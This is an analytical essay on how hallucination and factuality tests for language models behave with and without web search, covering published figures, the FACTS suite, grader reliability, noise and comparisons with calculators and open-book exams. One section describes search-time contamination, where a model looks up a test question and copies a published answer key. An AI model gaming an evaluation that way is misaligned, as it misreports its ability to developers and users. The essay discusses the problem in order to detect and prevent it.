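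In March 2026, OpenAI reported how much errors had fallen for GPT-5.3 Instant with and without web use. On questions about medicine, law and finance, the hallucination rate fell by 26.8% with web use and 19.7% without it. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, it fell by 22.5% with web use and 9.6% without it. These are relative reductions, so they don't show which condition had more errors to begin with. But on the flagged conversations, a closed-book test alone would have measured less than half the improvement that people using search received.

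The later reports are less clear about whether the tested models could search the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, gives results for three sets of prompts: some from fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, some from conversations that users had flagged for errors, and some difficult medical, legal and financial ones. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set. The grader had web access, but OpenAI doesn't state whether the tested models did. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, doesn't state this either. It covers only flagged conversations, and reports how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the one the user had flagged.

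In both documents, OpenAI warns that the rates are not the ones people experience in ChatGPT. In August it explained that it wanted difficult prompts to give researchers a sensitive signal over time. That makes sense if typical prompts had become too easy, as GPT-5.2's sub-1% rates suggest. But much of the 2025 test's appeal was that a reader could take 4.8% as a rough estimate of how often a ChatGPT response contained a major error, and the 2026 figures can't be used that way.

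Flagged conversations are also a biased sample. They come from failures of earlier models, which gives a new model an advantage, much as o4-mini had an advantage on questions that its competitors had missed. And users flag only the errors they notice. They will report a wrong date that they recognise in a summary of their own company's history, but not one that they believe about a stranger, even though the second error does more damage.

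The most widely quoted hallucination figure for Astra probably measures something like how often the model misstates its own capabilities, not how often it gets facts wrong. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure appears in a table of alignment results, and the text describes a test in which Astra was a third as likely as Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The two rates have almost exactly that ratio, so they may come from the same test.

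The figure also changed. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that the announcement first gave Astra 4.2%, then 2%, and by the next day 4.2% again, while Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed changes of a few percentage points to the exact version of the model, the software around it and the particular run, but changes of that size are about as large as a 4% rate itself. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test, not even the number of items. OpenAI also says in the announcement that its test results may differ slightly from ChatGPT's because of differences in system prompts and available tools, so even a developer's test of its own model isn't necessarily a test of the product.

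### Why SimpleQA stops working once search is on

SimpleQA's questions are hard to answer from memory but easy to answer with search because of how Wei and colleagues chose them. They picked questions on which models make mistakes but two people working independently can find the same answer. A model with a search engine can usually find that answer too.

Near the top of the scale, scores stop separating models. Suppose two models with search each have a true accuracy of 95% on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance alone will often put their scores a point apart, and could put them nearly two points apart. (The standard error of each score is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 points, so the 95% margin for the difference is about 1.9 points.) Faulty questions add to the problem, and SimpleQA has about 130 of them by Wei and colleagues' estimate. A model that scores 95% misses about 216 questions,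 so more than half of its misses could be faults in the test.

Scores are approaching the maximum even on tests designed for browsing. On BrowseComp, which requires models to find obscure facts online, OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra at 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 90.4% and Claude Fable 5 at 87.4%.

Braintrust's questions were harder for models with search, but the scores still bunched together:

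| Model | No search | You.com search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% |

Without search, the best and worst models were 47.9 points apart. When all the models used the same search tool, the gap was 5.6 points, and DeepSeek's model had overtaken Anthropic's.

A developer may learn little from such close scores, but they are useful to a buyer. If GLM-5.2 answers questions about the news as well as Claude Sonnet 5 when both can search, the buyer can choose on price, speed or how each behaves when a search fails. A test that shows large differences between models may be measuring something that won't matter in use. But the buyer has to be sure that the scores are close because the products are equally good, not because the test is too easy to reveal differences. The buyer can't tell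 which is the case from Haas and colleagues' questions with search on. Harder questions might make that possible, if the differences between models are larger than the noise that search adds.

### The search engine, the day and the answer key

In Braintrust's test, GPT-5.6 Terra beat Claude Sonnet 5 by 5.6 points when both used You.com and by 2.4 points when each used its own developer's search tool. The models and questions were the same, so the choice of search tool more than doubled the gap. Braintrust has an interest in showing that search tools need testing, but this comparison doesn't depend on which tool won.

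Tools with similar average scores can also differ on many individual questions. Claude's scores with the two tools were less than half a point apart, but its results differed on 198 of the 1,329 questions. It answered 102 of those correctly only with You.com and 96 only with Anthropic's tool. Some of these results would probably have differed between two runs with the same tool, since models don't always give the same answer. But a lawyer or journalist who relies on one tool would run into a different set of errors from a colleague using the other.

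Search results change with the date, and Fang and Mackenzie (2026), in *FactSearch*, a paper on automated fact-checking, point out that commercial search results can also vary with the user's location, limits on the number of requests and the software version. They call search a hidden confounding factor, because an evaluator who sees an error can't easily tell whether the model reasoned badly or the search engine returned different results.

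Sometimes the facts change too. With search, the models in Braintrust's test got 88.1% of sports questions right but only 74.6% of those about disasters and accidents. A tennis score is fixed once the match ends, while casualty figures and damage estimates change as a story develops, and sources disagree about them. A model that finds a more recent death toll than the one in the answer key can be marked wrong.

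Limits on the number of searches have a smaller effect. Evaluators usually cap searches per question because each one takes time and costs money. With You.com, GPT-5.6 Terra searched five or more times on 97 questions and got about 47 of those right. If a limit of four had turned all 47 into errors, its accuracy would have dropped by 3.5 points. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the model may already have had the right answer by its fourth search. Repeated searching was mostly a sign that the model was having difficulty, since accuracy was 91% on questions that took one search and 49% on those that took five or more.

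A more serious problem is that a model can search for the wording of a test question, find a page that contains both the question and the official answer, and copy the answer. Han and colleagues called this *search-time contamination* in 2025. Unlike leaked training data, it can affect a model that finished training before anyone wrote the test.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) finds some contamination in every medical benchmark it examines. The most contaminated was MedMCQA, an older benchmark for which the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions could be found on the web. A model that would get 60% of questions right through its own research would score 70% if it copied the answers to a quarter of them (25% + 0.6 × 75%). This is close to the worst case, because a model won't find every answer that is online.

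It isn't always obvious when a model's use of search counts as cheating. A model may legitimately look up Mohammed Racim's birth date in an encyclopedia, but finding it in a published copy of SimpleQA Verified is cheating, even if the model did the same thing in both cases. Search results should count only if the same search would help an ordinary user. An encyclopedia would help anyone who wanted to know about Racim, but there is no published answer key for the questions users will ask ChatGPT in the future.

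### When the grader searches too

A test with realistic prompts has no answer key, so a grader with web access has to check each claim. OpenAI's grader agreed with people 75% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret. The four models in the GPT-5 card got between 4.5% and 12.9% of their claims wrong, so even a grader that marked every claim as true would agree with a perfect checker about nine times in ten. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the claims for people to check. It may have picked disputed ones, or the people may have made many mistakes, as OpenAI's own review of the disagreements suggests.

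The GPT-5.2 results are somewhat reassuring about this kind of grader. If a grader wrongly flagged 3% of true claims, even a perfect model would appear to have a 3% error rate. With browsing on, GPT-5.2 had an error rate below 1% in five areas, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged many true claims in those areas.

Missed errors are harder to rule out. If a model repeats a mistake from a web page, a grader that searches for the same claim may find the same page and mark the claim as true, so the mistake won't appear in the error rate. This matters most in tool-enabled tests, because errors from bad sources are one of the main things these tests are meant to catch. Using a grader with a different search engine, or having specialists check a sample of claims, would help, though a widely copied error will appear in most search engines' results.

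Fang and Mackenzie built a fact-checker that combines results from five search engines and compared it with FacTool, an older system that uses Google results. With GPT-4 as the model in both, the new system judged 91% of claims correctly and the old one 84%. The test covered only 50 responses, and the FacTool figures come from a 2023 paper, so changes to the web or to GPT-4 could account for some of the gap. When reliable sources contradicted each other, the new system tended to mark the claim as false. That is a sensible precaution for a fact-checking tool, but it would inflate the error rate in a factuality test, where a model that gave either of Mother Teresa's documented birth dates might be marked wrong.

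These problems affect comparisons less than they affect absolute rates. If the same grader checks every model, it will make some of the same mistakes on all of them. OpenAI's evidence that gpt-5-thinking makes fewer errors than o3 is therefore stronger than its evidence that gpt-5-thinking's error rate is 4.5%.

### Separating noise from real differences

Evaluators can use generalizability theory, which the American psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, to work out how much each source of noise matters. For example, a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil's writing ability, the topic and the examiner. The theory splits the variance of the marks (their average squared distance from the mean) into a part for each of these. Testers can then predict how much more reliable the marks would be with a second examiner or a third essay.

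In a tool-enabled test, the models correspond to the pupils, and the questions, search engines and test days correspond to the topics and examiners. Anything that affects all models equally, such as a difficult set of questions, doesn't change how they compare. Interactions can distort the comparison, as when a search engine suits one model better than another.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that real differences between models have a variance of 4 squared percentage points, so a typical model is about 2 points from the average. Changing the search engine shifts the models' scores relative to one another with a variance of 3, and changing the day does so with a variance of 1. A single question adds far more noise, with a variance of, say, 800, because a model scores either 0 or 100 on it. Averaging over *n* questions divides this variance by *n*, so 1,000 questions reduce it to 0.8. Similarly,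 averaging over several engines or days divides the variance from each source by the number of engines or days.

| Test | Questions | Engine | Day | Total noise | Share of variance from real differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, 1 engine, 1 day | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 45% |
| 4,000 questions, 1 engine, 1 day | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.2 | 49% |
| 1,000 questions, 1 engine, 5 days | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 50% |
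| 1,000 questions, 3 engines, 1 day | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 59% |

The last column, which testers call the generalizability coefficient, is 4 divided by the sum of 4 and the total noise. With these numbers, adding two more engines helps a good deal, but writing 3,000 more questions is almost a waste of money. The usual margin of error covers only the questions, so an evaluator who looked at nothing else would miss most of the noise.

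All of this assumes that the evaluator wants to learn about the model in general, whatever search engine it uses. But a ChatGPT user always gets OpenAI's search tool, so they also want to know how well the model works with it. For that user, the engine's 3 points of variance count as a real difference between products rather than noise. In the first row of the table, real differences then rise to 7 of the 8.8 points of variance, or 80%, which makes the test a good guide to the products even though it is a poor guide to the models.

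Search engines make tool-enabled scores unreliable for a researcher who wants to compare models. But for somebody choosing a chatbot, a good search engine is one of the reasons to choose it, so its effect on the score is useful. That answers much of the complaint about unreliability, though the day of the test and leaked answers can still distort the scores for both groups.

An evaluator would have to run several models on the same questions with several search engines on several days to replace the invented numbers with real ones. Braintrust did part of this by testing combinations of models and search set-ups. It found that the set-up explained more of the variance in accuracy than the model did, but one of the set-ups was no search at all, which must account for much of the variance that the set-up explained.

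### Controlling the search, and what it costs

A test can remove differences between engines by giving every model the same one, as Braintrust did with You.com and Google has done in one of its own tests, but the test then no longer matches the product. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 84.8% with You.com and 81.2% with OpenAI's tool, so the shared engine would have made OpenAI's product look better than it was. With OpenAI's tool, the model also made fewer searches per question but took about a third longer to answer. Developers can train a model to use their own search tool, and a test with a shared engine doesn't measure any gain from that training.

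Fang and Mackenzie run their search software on their own computers so that other researchers can use identical settings. The benefit is limited because the software sends each query to Brave, DuckDuckGo and three other public search engines, whose rankings Fang and Mackenzie don't control. They also acknowledge that results will change as the web does.

Only a frozen collection of pages solves this completely. If every model searches the same saved copies, an evaluator can repeat the test years later and know that any change in the score came from the model. But a frozen collection can't include news published after the pages were saved. And if the evaluator saves mainly pages that are relevant to the questions, finding the right one will be much easier than it is on the web, and the test will miss the errors that come from choosing a bad source. Adding millions of irrelevant and unreliable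 pages would make the test more realistic, but also much more expensive.

Blocklists are a simpler defence against leaked answers. When OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.2 could find mistakes in laboratory protocols with browsing on, it filtered out results from a list of banned sites. It then used a classifier to check the records of each run for cheating, and staff reviewed everything the classifier flagged. A short blocklist makes a test only slightly less realistic, but a longer one may remove sites that ordinary users depend on. People also tend to copy answer keys to new sites faster than evaluators can find the copies.

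Outside evaluators can't inspect a developer's search tool so closely. According to Braintrust, OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools give outside developers the model's queries and the pages it cites, but not the passages it read. Someone testing with these tools can therefore see that a model opened a suspicious page, but not what it found there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* recommends records that auditors can inspect, and developers could provide these without changing the product.

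The same paper suggests using private or newly generated questions. Neither makes the test less realistic, and new questions can also cover recent events. But questions are harder to keep private in a tool-enabled test than in a closed-book one, because the model sends part of each question to a search company in every run.

Repeating the test costs money but doesn't make it less realistic. At the prices Braintrust recorded, running all 1,329 questions costs about $62 with GPT-5.6 Terra and OpenAI's search tool, and about $153 with Claude Sonnet 5 and Anthropic's. An evaluator could run both once a week for ten weeks for around $2,150. Testing long answers would cost more, since a grader has to look up every claim. But for short factual questions, evaluators have little excuse for publishing a score from a single day, or an average without the range, because a person using the product gets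 one answer on one day.

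## The case for publishing both scores

ChatGPT browses by default, but many requests from outside developers' software come without a browsing tool, so OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to browse well for up-to-date information and to hallucinate less when it relies on its own knowledge. If a change in training improved browsing but damaged recall, ChatGPT's users would benefit and many of the developers' customers would be worse off. A single score, measured either with browsing or without it, would reflect only one of these effects.

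OpenAI therefore tested GPT-5's biographies and explanations with and without browsing. Developers more often highlight results for only one condition. xAI gave Grok 4.1 web search tools when measuring its hallucinations on questions sampled from real use. Anthropic summarises the factual accuracy of Claude Mythos 5.1 using closed-book questions. Someone choosing between the two companies' models can't compare these results. Publishing both scores would help, but the companies would still be using different questions, so comparing their models also requires tests that run every developer's models under both conditions.

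### How Google's FACTS suite works

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-part test of this kind that Google built. Kaggle, Google's platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the test and keeps some questions private so that developers can't train on them.

The Parametric part is a closed-book test of 2,104 questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files* (Tommy Morgan). The researchers started with questions that reflected the interests of many users, then favoured the least common topics among them because popular ones are too easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with search, drafted an answer to each question, and the researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer. Developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia, so the models should have had a chance to learn these facts. Five models with publicly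 available weights then tried the questions without search, and the researchers removed any question that at least one of them answered correctly. None of the five was in the final comparison, where this filtering would have put them at a disadvantage. Three people checked each question and answer.

The Search part has 1,884 questions from four sources:

- People wrote 328 questions that a single search wouldn't answer and that Gemini 1.5 got wrong even with search.
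- Another 932 began as simple questions from Wikipedia, which the researchers made harder by replacing a name with a description. "John Lennon", for example, might become "Yoko Ono's spouse".
- A further 268 require combining several Wikipedia pages. One asks for the sum of three Olympic boxers' birth years.
- The last 356 follow a chain of links in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. One asks for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

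Three raters had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years, so this part can't test how models handle breaking news. The researchers also removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without search. Here they did use a model from the comparison, which may have lowered its score. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest Search score of the 15 models, 60.0%, well below other small models such as GPT-5 mini (67.9%).

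Every model gets the same search engine, Brave, and the same description of how to call it. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) explains that this separates the models' abilities from differences in custom search settings.

The other two parts give the model material to work from. In Grounding, it gets a document and a request, such as to summarise why a company's revenue fell, and must answer using only the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge the responses and fail any that contain an unsupported claim or are too vague to be useful. In Multimodal, the model answers questions about images. Its answer must include the essential facts from a human-written list and must not contradict the list or the image. For example, a response fails if it identifies a Mexican locomotive but gives the wrong year for its introduction.

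The overall FACTS Score is the plain average of a model's accuracy on the four parts. Cheng and colleagues write that analysing the parts separately gives the most complete picture and offer the average to make comparison easier.

### What the average hides

Two models from 2025 with nearly equal averages show how much information it loses:

| Part | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-4.1 | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
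| Parametric (closed-book) | 30.6 | 51.5 | −20.9 |
| Search | 73.2 | 64.6 | +8.6 |
| Grounding | 62.1 | 45.6 | +16.5 |
| Multimodal | 39.2 | 40.1 | −0.9 |
| FACTS Score | 51.3 | 50.5 | +0.8 |

The 0.8-point lead in the last row is probably noise. The margins of error that Cheng and colleagues report for each part combine to about 1.9 points for the difference between the averages. The closed-book and search differences both exceed their margins of about 3 points, so both are real. A reader who sees only the averages would conclude that the models are about equally factual, when GPT-4.1 is much better without search and Claude is clearly better with it.

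Which of the two models ranks higher also depends on the weights. If an evaluator combines only the closed-book and search scores, with weight *w* on the closed-book score, Claude's lead over GPT-4.1 is 8.6(1 − *w*) − 20.9*w*, or 8.6 − 29.5*w*. Claude is ahead only when *w* is below about 29%, and GPT-4.1 leads above that.

| Weighting | Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | 73.2 | 64.6 |
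| 75% search, 25% closed-book | 62.6 | 61.3 |
| 50% search, 50% closed-book | 51.9 | 58.1 |
| Closed-book only | 30.6 | 51.5 |

The full FACTS Score is just as sensitive to small changes. The closed-book part counts for 25% of it. Raising that to 28%, and splitting the rest equally among the other three parts, would put GPT-4.1 in front.

These figures all measure accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. With search, Claude abstained on 16.9% of the questions and GPT-4.1 on 3.7%, so Claude was wrong on about 10% and GPT-4.1 on about 32%. Without search, Claude was wrong on about 56% and GPT-4.1 on about 45%. Someone who wants as few wrong answers as possible should therefore prefer Claude unless the closed-book test gets more than about two-thirds of the weight. For someone who cares only about accuracy, that threshold is 29%.

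An average can also make progress hard to interpret. In 2026, The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI leaderboards, reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had taken the lead with an average of 67.71. That is lower than the 68.8 that Cheng and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro, even though the newer model scored higher on both the closed-book and search parts. Either the newer model lost nearly nine points on the other two parts combined, or the test had changed.

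### Who should choose the weights

Google chose equal weights, and there's no sign that it did so to favour its own models. Gemini 3 Pro came first on both the closed-book and search parts, so it would have led under any weighting of those two. But nothing suggests that people need a model's memory exactly as often as its search skills.

It isn't clear what "equal" weight should mean, because there is more than one way to calculate it and neither method described here is wrong. The models' closed-book scores range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while their search scores range only from 60.0% to 83.8%, so the closed-book scores affect the ranking much more in a plain average. An evaluator could correct for this by measuring each difference in standard deviations, the typical spread of the 15 models' scores. Claude is then about 1.1 standard deviations behind GPT-4.1 without search and 1.3 ahead with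 it, so it wins an equally weighted comparison that it lost by six points on the original scale.

The people who will use a model are best placed to choose how to weight the two scores, because they know, or can find out, how often it will have a search tool. A law firm that keeps search off to protect its clients should give the closed-book score all the weight. A company that sends a tenth of its requests without search might give that score 10%.

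A public leaderboard serves all these people, so no single set of weights is right for all of them. OpenAI could publish the share of requests that reach its models without a browsing tool, which would at least settle the weights for its customers as a whole. It has only described these requests as "many". Until developers release such figures, a leaderboard can keep an average for readers in a hurry, but it should also let readers sort by each score and set their own weights.

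### Advertising, cost and the model's own choice

When both scores come from the same prompts and appear in the same table, a journalist or a competitor can at least point out the worse one. Critics worry, with some basis, that the developer will advertise the better one. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI highlighted the sub-1% rates with browsing on and gave no matching figure in the text for browsing off. But a developer who publishes only one score can also pick the flattering condition, and then nobody outside the company can see the other score.

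Testing twice costs more, but the closed-book run is the cheaper one. On FACTS Search, models made between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question on average, or roughly 6,000 to 9,000 searches for each model. A closed-book run needs none, so an evaluator who already pays for search can add one for little extra. Adding search is a bigger expense for a university group that has only run closed-book tests, but the group could use a random sample of questions. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the margin of error would be about 4 points for each model's score and about 5.7 points for the difference between two models. A sample of that size could detect a lead as large as Claude's 8.6 points over GPT-4.1 with search.

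A more serious objection is that in many products the model decides whether to search, so a test that always forces it to search and a test that never lets it search both differ from the product. The product's accuracy may not fall between the two scores. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model gets 45 right either way, 40 only with search, 5 only from memory (because a web page misleads it) and 10 wrong either way. It would score 50% without search and 85% with forced search. If it chose the better method for every question, it would score 90%, and if it always chose the worse one, 45%.

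FACTS Search lets the model decide whether to search, but the researchers picked questions likely to need a search, so it is a weak test of whether the model searches at the right times. The remedy is to also run the model with the product's default settings and record which questions it searches on.

### What a report needs to state

Two scores are of little use if readers can't tell how the evaluator produced them. A usable report needs to give seven details for each score:

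| Detail | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Tools available | Readers can't tell whether the score applies to a product with search or without it. |
| Tools actually used | A model that could search but seldom did looks the same as one that searched every time. |
| Search engine | Readers may credit the model with the strengths of a particular engine. |
| Date of the test | Nobody can tell whether changes to the web explain a different result later. |
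| Source of the prompts | Readers may mistake an error rate on deliberately hard questions for the rate in everyday use. |
| Denominator | A percentage of claims may pass for a percentage of responses. |
| Abstentions | A model that often declines to answer looks as unreliable as one that makes things up. |

The FACTS paper reports nearly all of this for its Search part, including each model's average number of searches and abstention rate, but not the dates on which the models ran their searches. Its closed-book results show why abstentions belong on the list. GPT-5 mini had the second-lowest accuracy of the 15 models (16.0%), but it declined to answer 67.6% of the questions and gave the fewest wrong answers.

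OpenAI's recent reports include some of these details and omit others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, found that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged. In August, OpenAI reported a much larger improvement, roughly 60% over GPT-5.5 Instant. The update to Sol and the different comparison model may explain the difference. A change in the search settings could also have contributed, but readers can't check this because neither document includes a sentence stating whether the models could search.

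## Is a search tool an accommodation or a change to the test?

Even when an evaluator fully reports a model's scores with and without search, readers can disagree about what the gap means. Suppose a model answers 50% of questions correctly without search and 85% with it. One reader might conclude that the closed-book test understated what the model can do, and another that the search engine supplied many of the answers. Schools and licensing boards have had the same disagreement about reading tests aloud, calculators and reference books, and have run large experiments to try to settle it.

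### How testers judge a changed condition

The 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* distinguishes accommodations from modifications by their effect on the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. AERA's *Standards for Education and Psychological Testing*, a set of briefing slides from one of the three associations that publish the Standards, describes an accommodation as a change that keeps the intended construct and gives scores comparable with those from the ordinary test. A modification changes the construct, so the scores may not be comparable.

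NCME's *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities* (2025), a training module from another of the associations, gives the example of a student with severely impaired vision who is taking a history exam. The school wants to find out what the student knows about history, so it has someone read the questions aloud. Similarly, a law graduate whose brain injury affects motor control might use a laptop in the bar exam, because the exam tests fitness to practise law, not handwriting.

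Reading a test aloud has different effects in different subjects. If a pupil with dyslexia can work out how many 45-seat buses 200 children need but struggles to read the question, having it read aloud removes a barrier unrelated to division. In a reading-comprehension test, the person reading aloud does part of the task, and the mark reflects how well the pupil understands speech. The testing researcher Stephen Sireci came to this conclusion in a review summarised by NAGB, the board that sets policy for the main national test of American pupils. He thought it might still be right to read the passage to some pupils, but not to combine their scores with those of pupils who read it themselves.

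A school could avoid the problem by defining comprehension as understanding a text, whether read or heard. Reading the passage aloud would then be an accommodation. The pupil, the passage and the person reading aloud are the same whichever definition the school uses, so whether the help is an accommodation or a change to the test depends on what the test is meant to measure.

In 1994 the testing specialist S. E. Phillips proposed five questions for deciding whether to grant a request:

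1. Would the change alter the skills that the test measures?
2. Would the scores mean something different from scores under standard conditions?
3. Would people without a disability benefit from the same change?
4. Could the person adapt to standard conditions?
5. Is there reason to doubt the evidence of disability, or the procedure for granting requests?

A "yes" to any of these questions counts against the request. The third is the easiest to test experimentally, and researchers have studied it extensively.

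### Who gains from the change

According to the interaction hypothesis, a valid accommodation raises the scores of people who face the barrier and does not change anyone else's. For pupils with a disability, this means that their average gain must be above zero and the average gain for other pupils must be zero. A weaker version, called differential boost, requires only that pupils with a disability gain more on average than other pupils. Average gains of 8 points for pupils with a disability and 3 points for other pupils would satisfy the weaker version but not the original.

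An experiment with Texas third-graders supported the original version. Researchers randomly assigned children with dyslexia and average readers to take the state reading test under standard or changed conditions. Under the changed conditions, children took the test over two sessions, and an adult read out the proper nouns and the comprehension questions but not the passages. Only the children with dyslexia benefited. Their odds of passing rose sevenfold, which would raise a 20% chance of passing to about 64%.

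Other experiments have had less clear results. Sireci, Scarpati and Li reviewed this research in 2005. In an earlier version of the review, they had found more than 150 studies of accommodations, but only 40 measured effects on the scores of pupils with disabilities or pupils learning English. The pupils and the accommodations varied too much for firm conclusions about most accommodations. Extra time tended to help everyone, but it helped pupils with disabilities more. They therefore favoured loosening the hypothesis to something like differential boost.

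Phillips's third question seems too strict, because it counts against giving anyone extra time if extra time helps everyone. Perhaps the time limit was too short for many pupils, even though the test wasn't meant to measure speed. The National Research Council's *Keeping Score for All* (2004) describes the purpose of an accommodation as making scores depend less on irrelevant factors, and an irrelevant factor can hold back a whole class. The sensible response is then to change the conditions for all the pupils.

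Differential boost has the opposite weakness, because a change can pass it and still alter the construct. Two 2014 meta-analyses of studies on reading aloud, one by Buzick and Stone and the other by Li, found that pupils with and without disabilities gained more in reading tests than in mathematics tests. In reading, the pupils with disabilities gained more than the others. So reading a comprehension passage aloud passes the test of differential boost, although it is the standard example of a modification. It passes because a pupil who can't decode print gains a lot when somebody else does the decoding.

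A difference in gains can also be meaningless when some pupils score near the top of the scale, since pupils who already get 95% can gain at most 5 points. Data on who gains can help check a claim that a barrier is irrelevant to what the test measures, but they can't establish which barriers are.

### Calculators and the questions they spoil

Calculators are a closer parallel to search than reading aloud is, because testing organisations have considered giving them to everyone. Loyd reported in 1991 that the effect of a calculator depended on the type of question. Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell studied this in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning* (1995), using 70 questions from the SAT, the American university admissions test. They let a random half of the students, who came from 275 high schools, use calculators.

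The calculators made some questions easier and others harder, and had no effect on the rest. They also made some questions better measures of mathematical reasoning and others worse. They could affect both hard and easy questions, so a test designer couldn't predict the effect from difficulty alone.

A calculator can make a test question worse by changing the skill it measures. Suppose a test asks which is larger, 7/9 or 10/13. Without a calculator, a pupil has to know how to compare fractions, perhaps by converting them to 91/117 and 90/117. With one, the pupil does two divisions and compares 0.778 with 0.769. Lawrence and Dorans (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, found that some SAT questions became unsuitable once students could use calculators, because they then measured quite different skills.

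Allowing a tool may not affect most questions in a well-designed test. Morgan and Stevens (1991), in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use*, gave nearly 7,000 students trial versions of the Advanced Placement calculus exams, which American high school students take for university credit. One section had 40 questions that students could answer without a calculator, and about half the students could use one anyway. Having a calculator substantially improved performance on only three of these questions. Students without calculators also answered more consistently across questions, so their scores were slightly better evidence of a single underlying ability. A second section had questions that required a calculator, and everyone could use one.

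*Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions* (Bridgeman, Cline and Levin, 2008) recommended an adjustment of only about four percentage points for the questions that a calculator was likely to affect, and no adjustment for most of the others. These effects are tiny compared with the effect of search on factuality tests. A student with a calculator still has to set up a calculus problem, but a search engine can return the exact date that a SimpleQA question asks for. SimpleQA with search is therefore much more like the fraction question than the calculus exam.

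A calculator can be standard equipment in one section of a test and an accommodation in another. The College Board, which runs the SAT, began allowing calculators in 1994, added a section without them in 2016, and removed that section when the test went digital in 2023 and 2024. The current software has a built-in graphing calculator, which the test-preparation company Magoosh calls a very powerful tool in its guide *Calculator use on the SAT*. For sections without calculators, the College Board lets students whose disabilities affect calculation request a basic one, without graphing.

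A test designer who lets everyone use a calculator also has to reconsider the questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from AI. Developers often test models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A good score on those problems doesn't predict how a model will do with larger numbers. Similarly, questions designed to be hard to answer from memory give an incomplete picture of a model's ability to search.

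### What happened when physicians could look things up

Open-book exams are an even closer comparison, because students look up facts. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies. People tended to take longer over open-book exams. In the studies that compared performance, students generally did better on closed-book exams, particularly where they had prepared more for them. The reviewers concluded that the evidence didn't justify using only one format and suggested that licensing bodies might combine the two.

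These results are a reason for caution about comparisons in which students know the format in advance. If they study less because they expect to have the book, the two groups differ in knowledge as well as in exam conditions. This is less of a problem in a randomised trial whose participants have already done their learning.

Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, ran such a trial for the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in adult medicine. They randomly assigned 825 physicians to four groups. Two groups took a closed-book exam and two could consult UpToDate, an online medical reference. In each pair, one group had the usual time and the other had an extra 15 minutes. All answered the same 120 questions, in two modules of 60.

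The main question was whether the exam could still distinguish between stronger and weaker physicians. To find out, the researchers estimated each question's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. In a common version of the model they used, that chance is

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the physician's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. The average discrimination was 0.34 in the closed-book groups and 0.39 in the open-book groups. Take two physicians, one a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, and a question of medium difficulty. A discrimination of 0.34 puts their chances of answering correctly about 17 percentage points apart, and 0.39 puts them about 19 points apart. (Some software scales *a* differently, which would make both gaps wider.) Access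 to the reference therefore made the exam slightly better at telling the two apart.

Kuehn (2017), covering the trial for the news service Medscape, reported that stronger physicians seemed to gain more from the reference. The interaction hypothesis predicts the opposite for an accommodation. A physician who already suspects the right diagnosis knows what to look up and can recognise the relevant paragraph.

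Lipner and colleagues also found that a single strong factor explained performance with or without the reference, and concluded that the reference hadn't changed what the exam measured. When ABIM (2017) announced the results, Lipner said the open-book exam had not become solely a test of retrieving information. The board expected little effect on the pass rate and introduced open-book options in 2018.

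This is the most encouraging result in the human research for supporters of tool-enabled tests. The reference made the exam more like medical practice without turning it into a different exam. I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017) reports a survey after the trial in which 87% of respondents thought the open-book format reflected how they practised.

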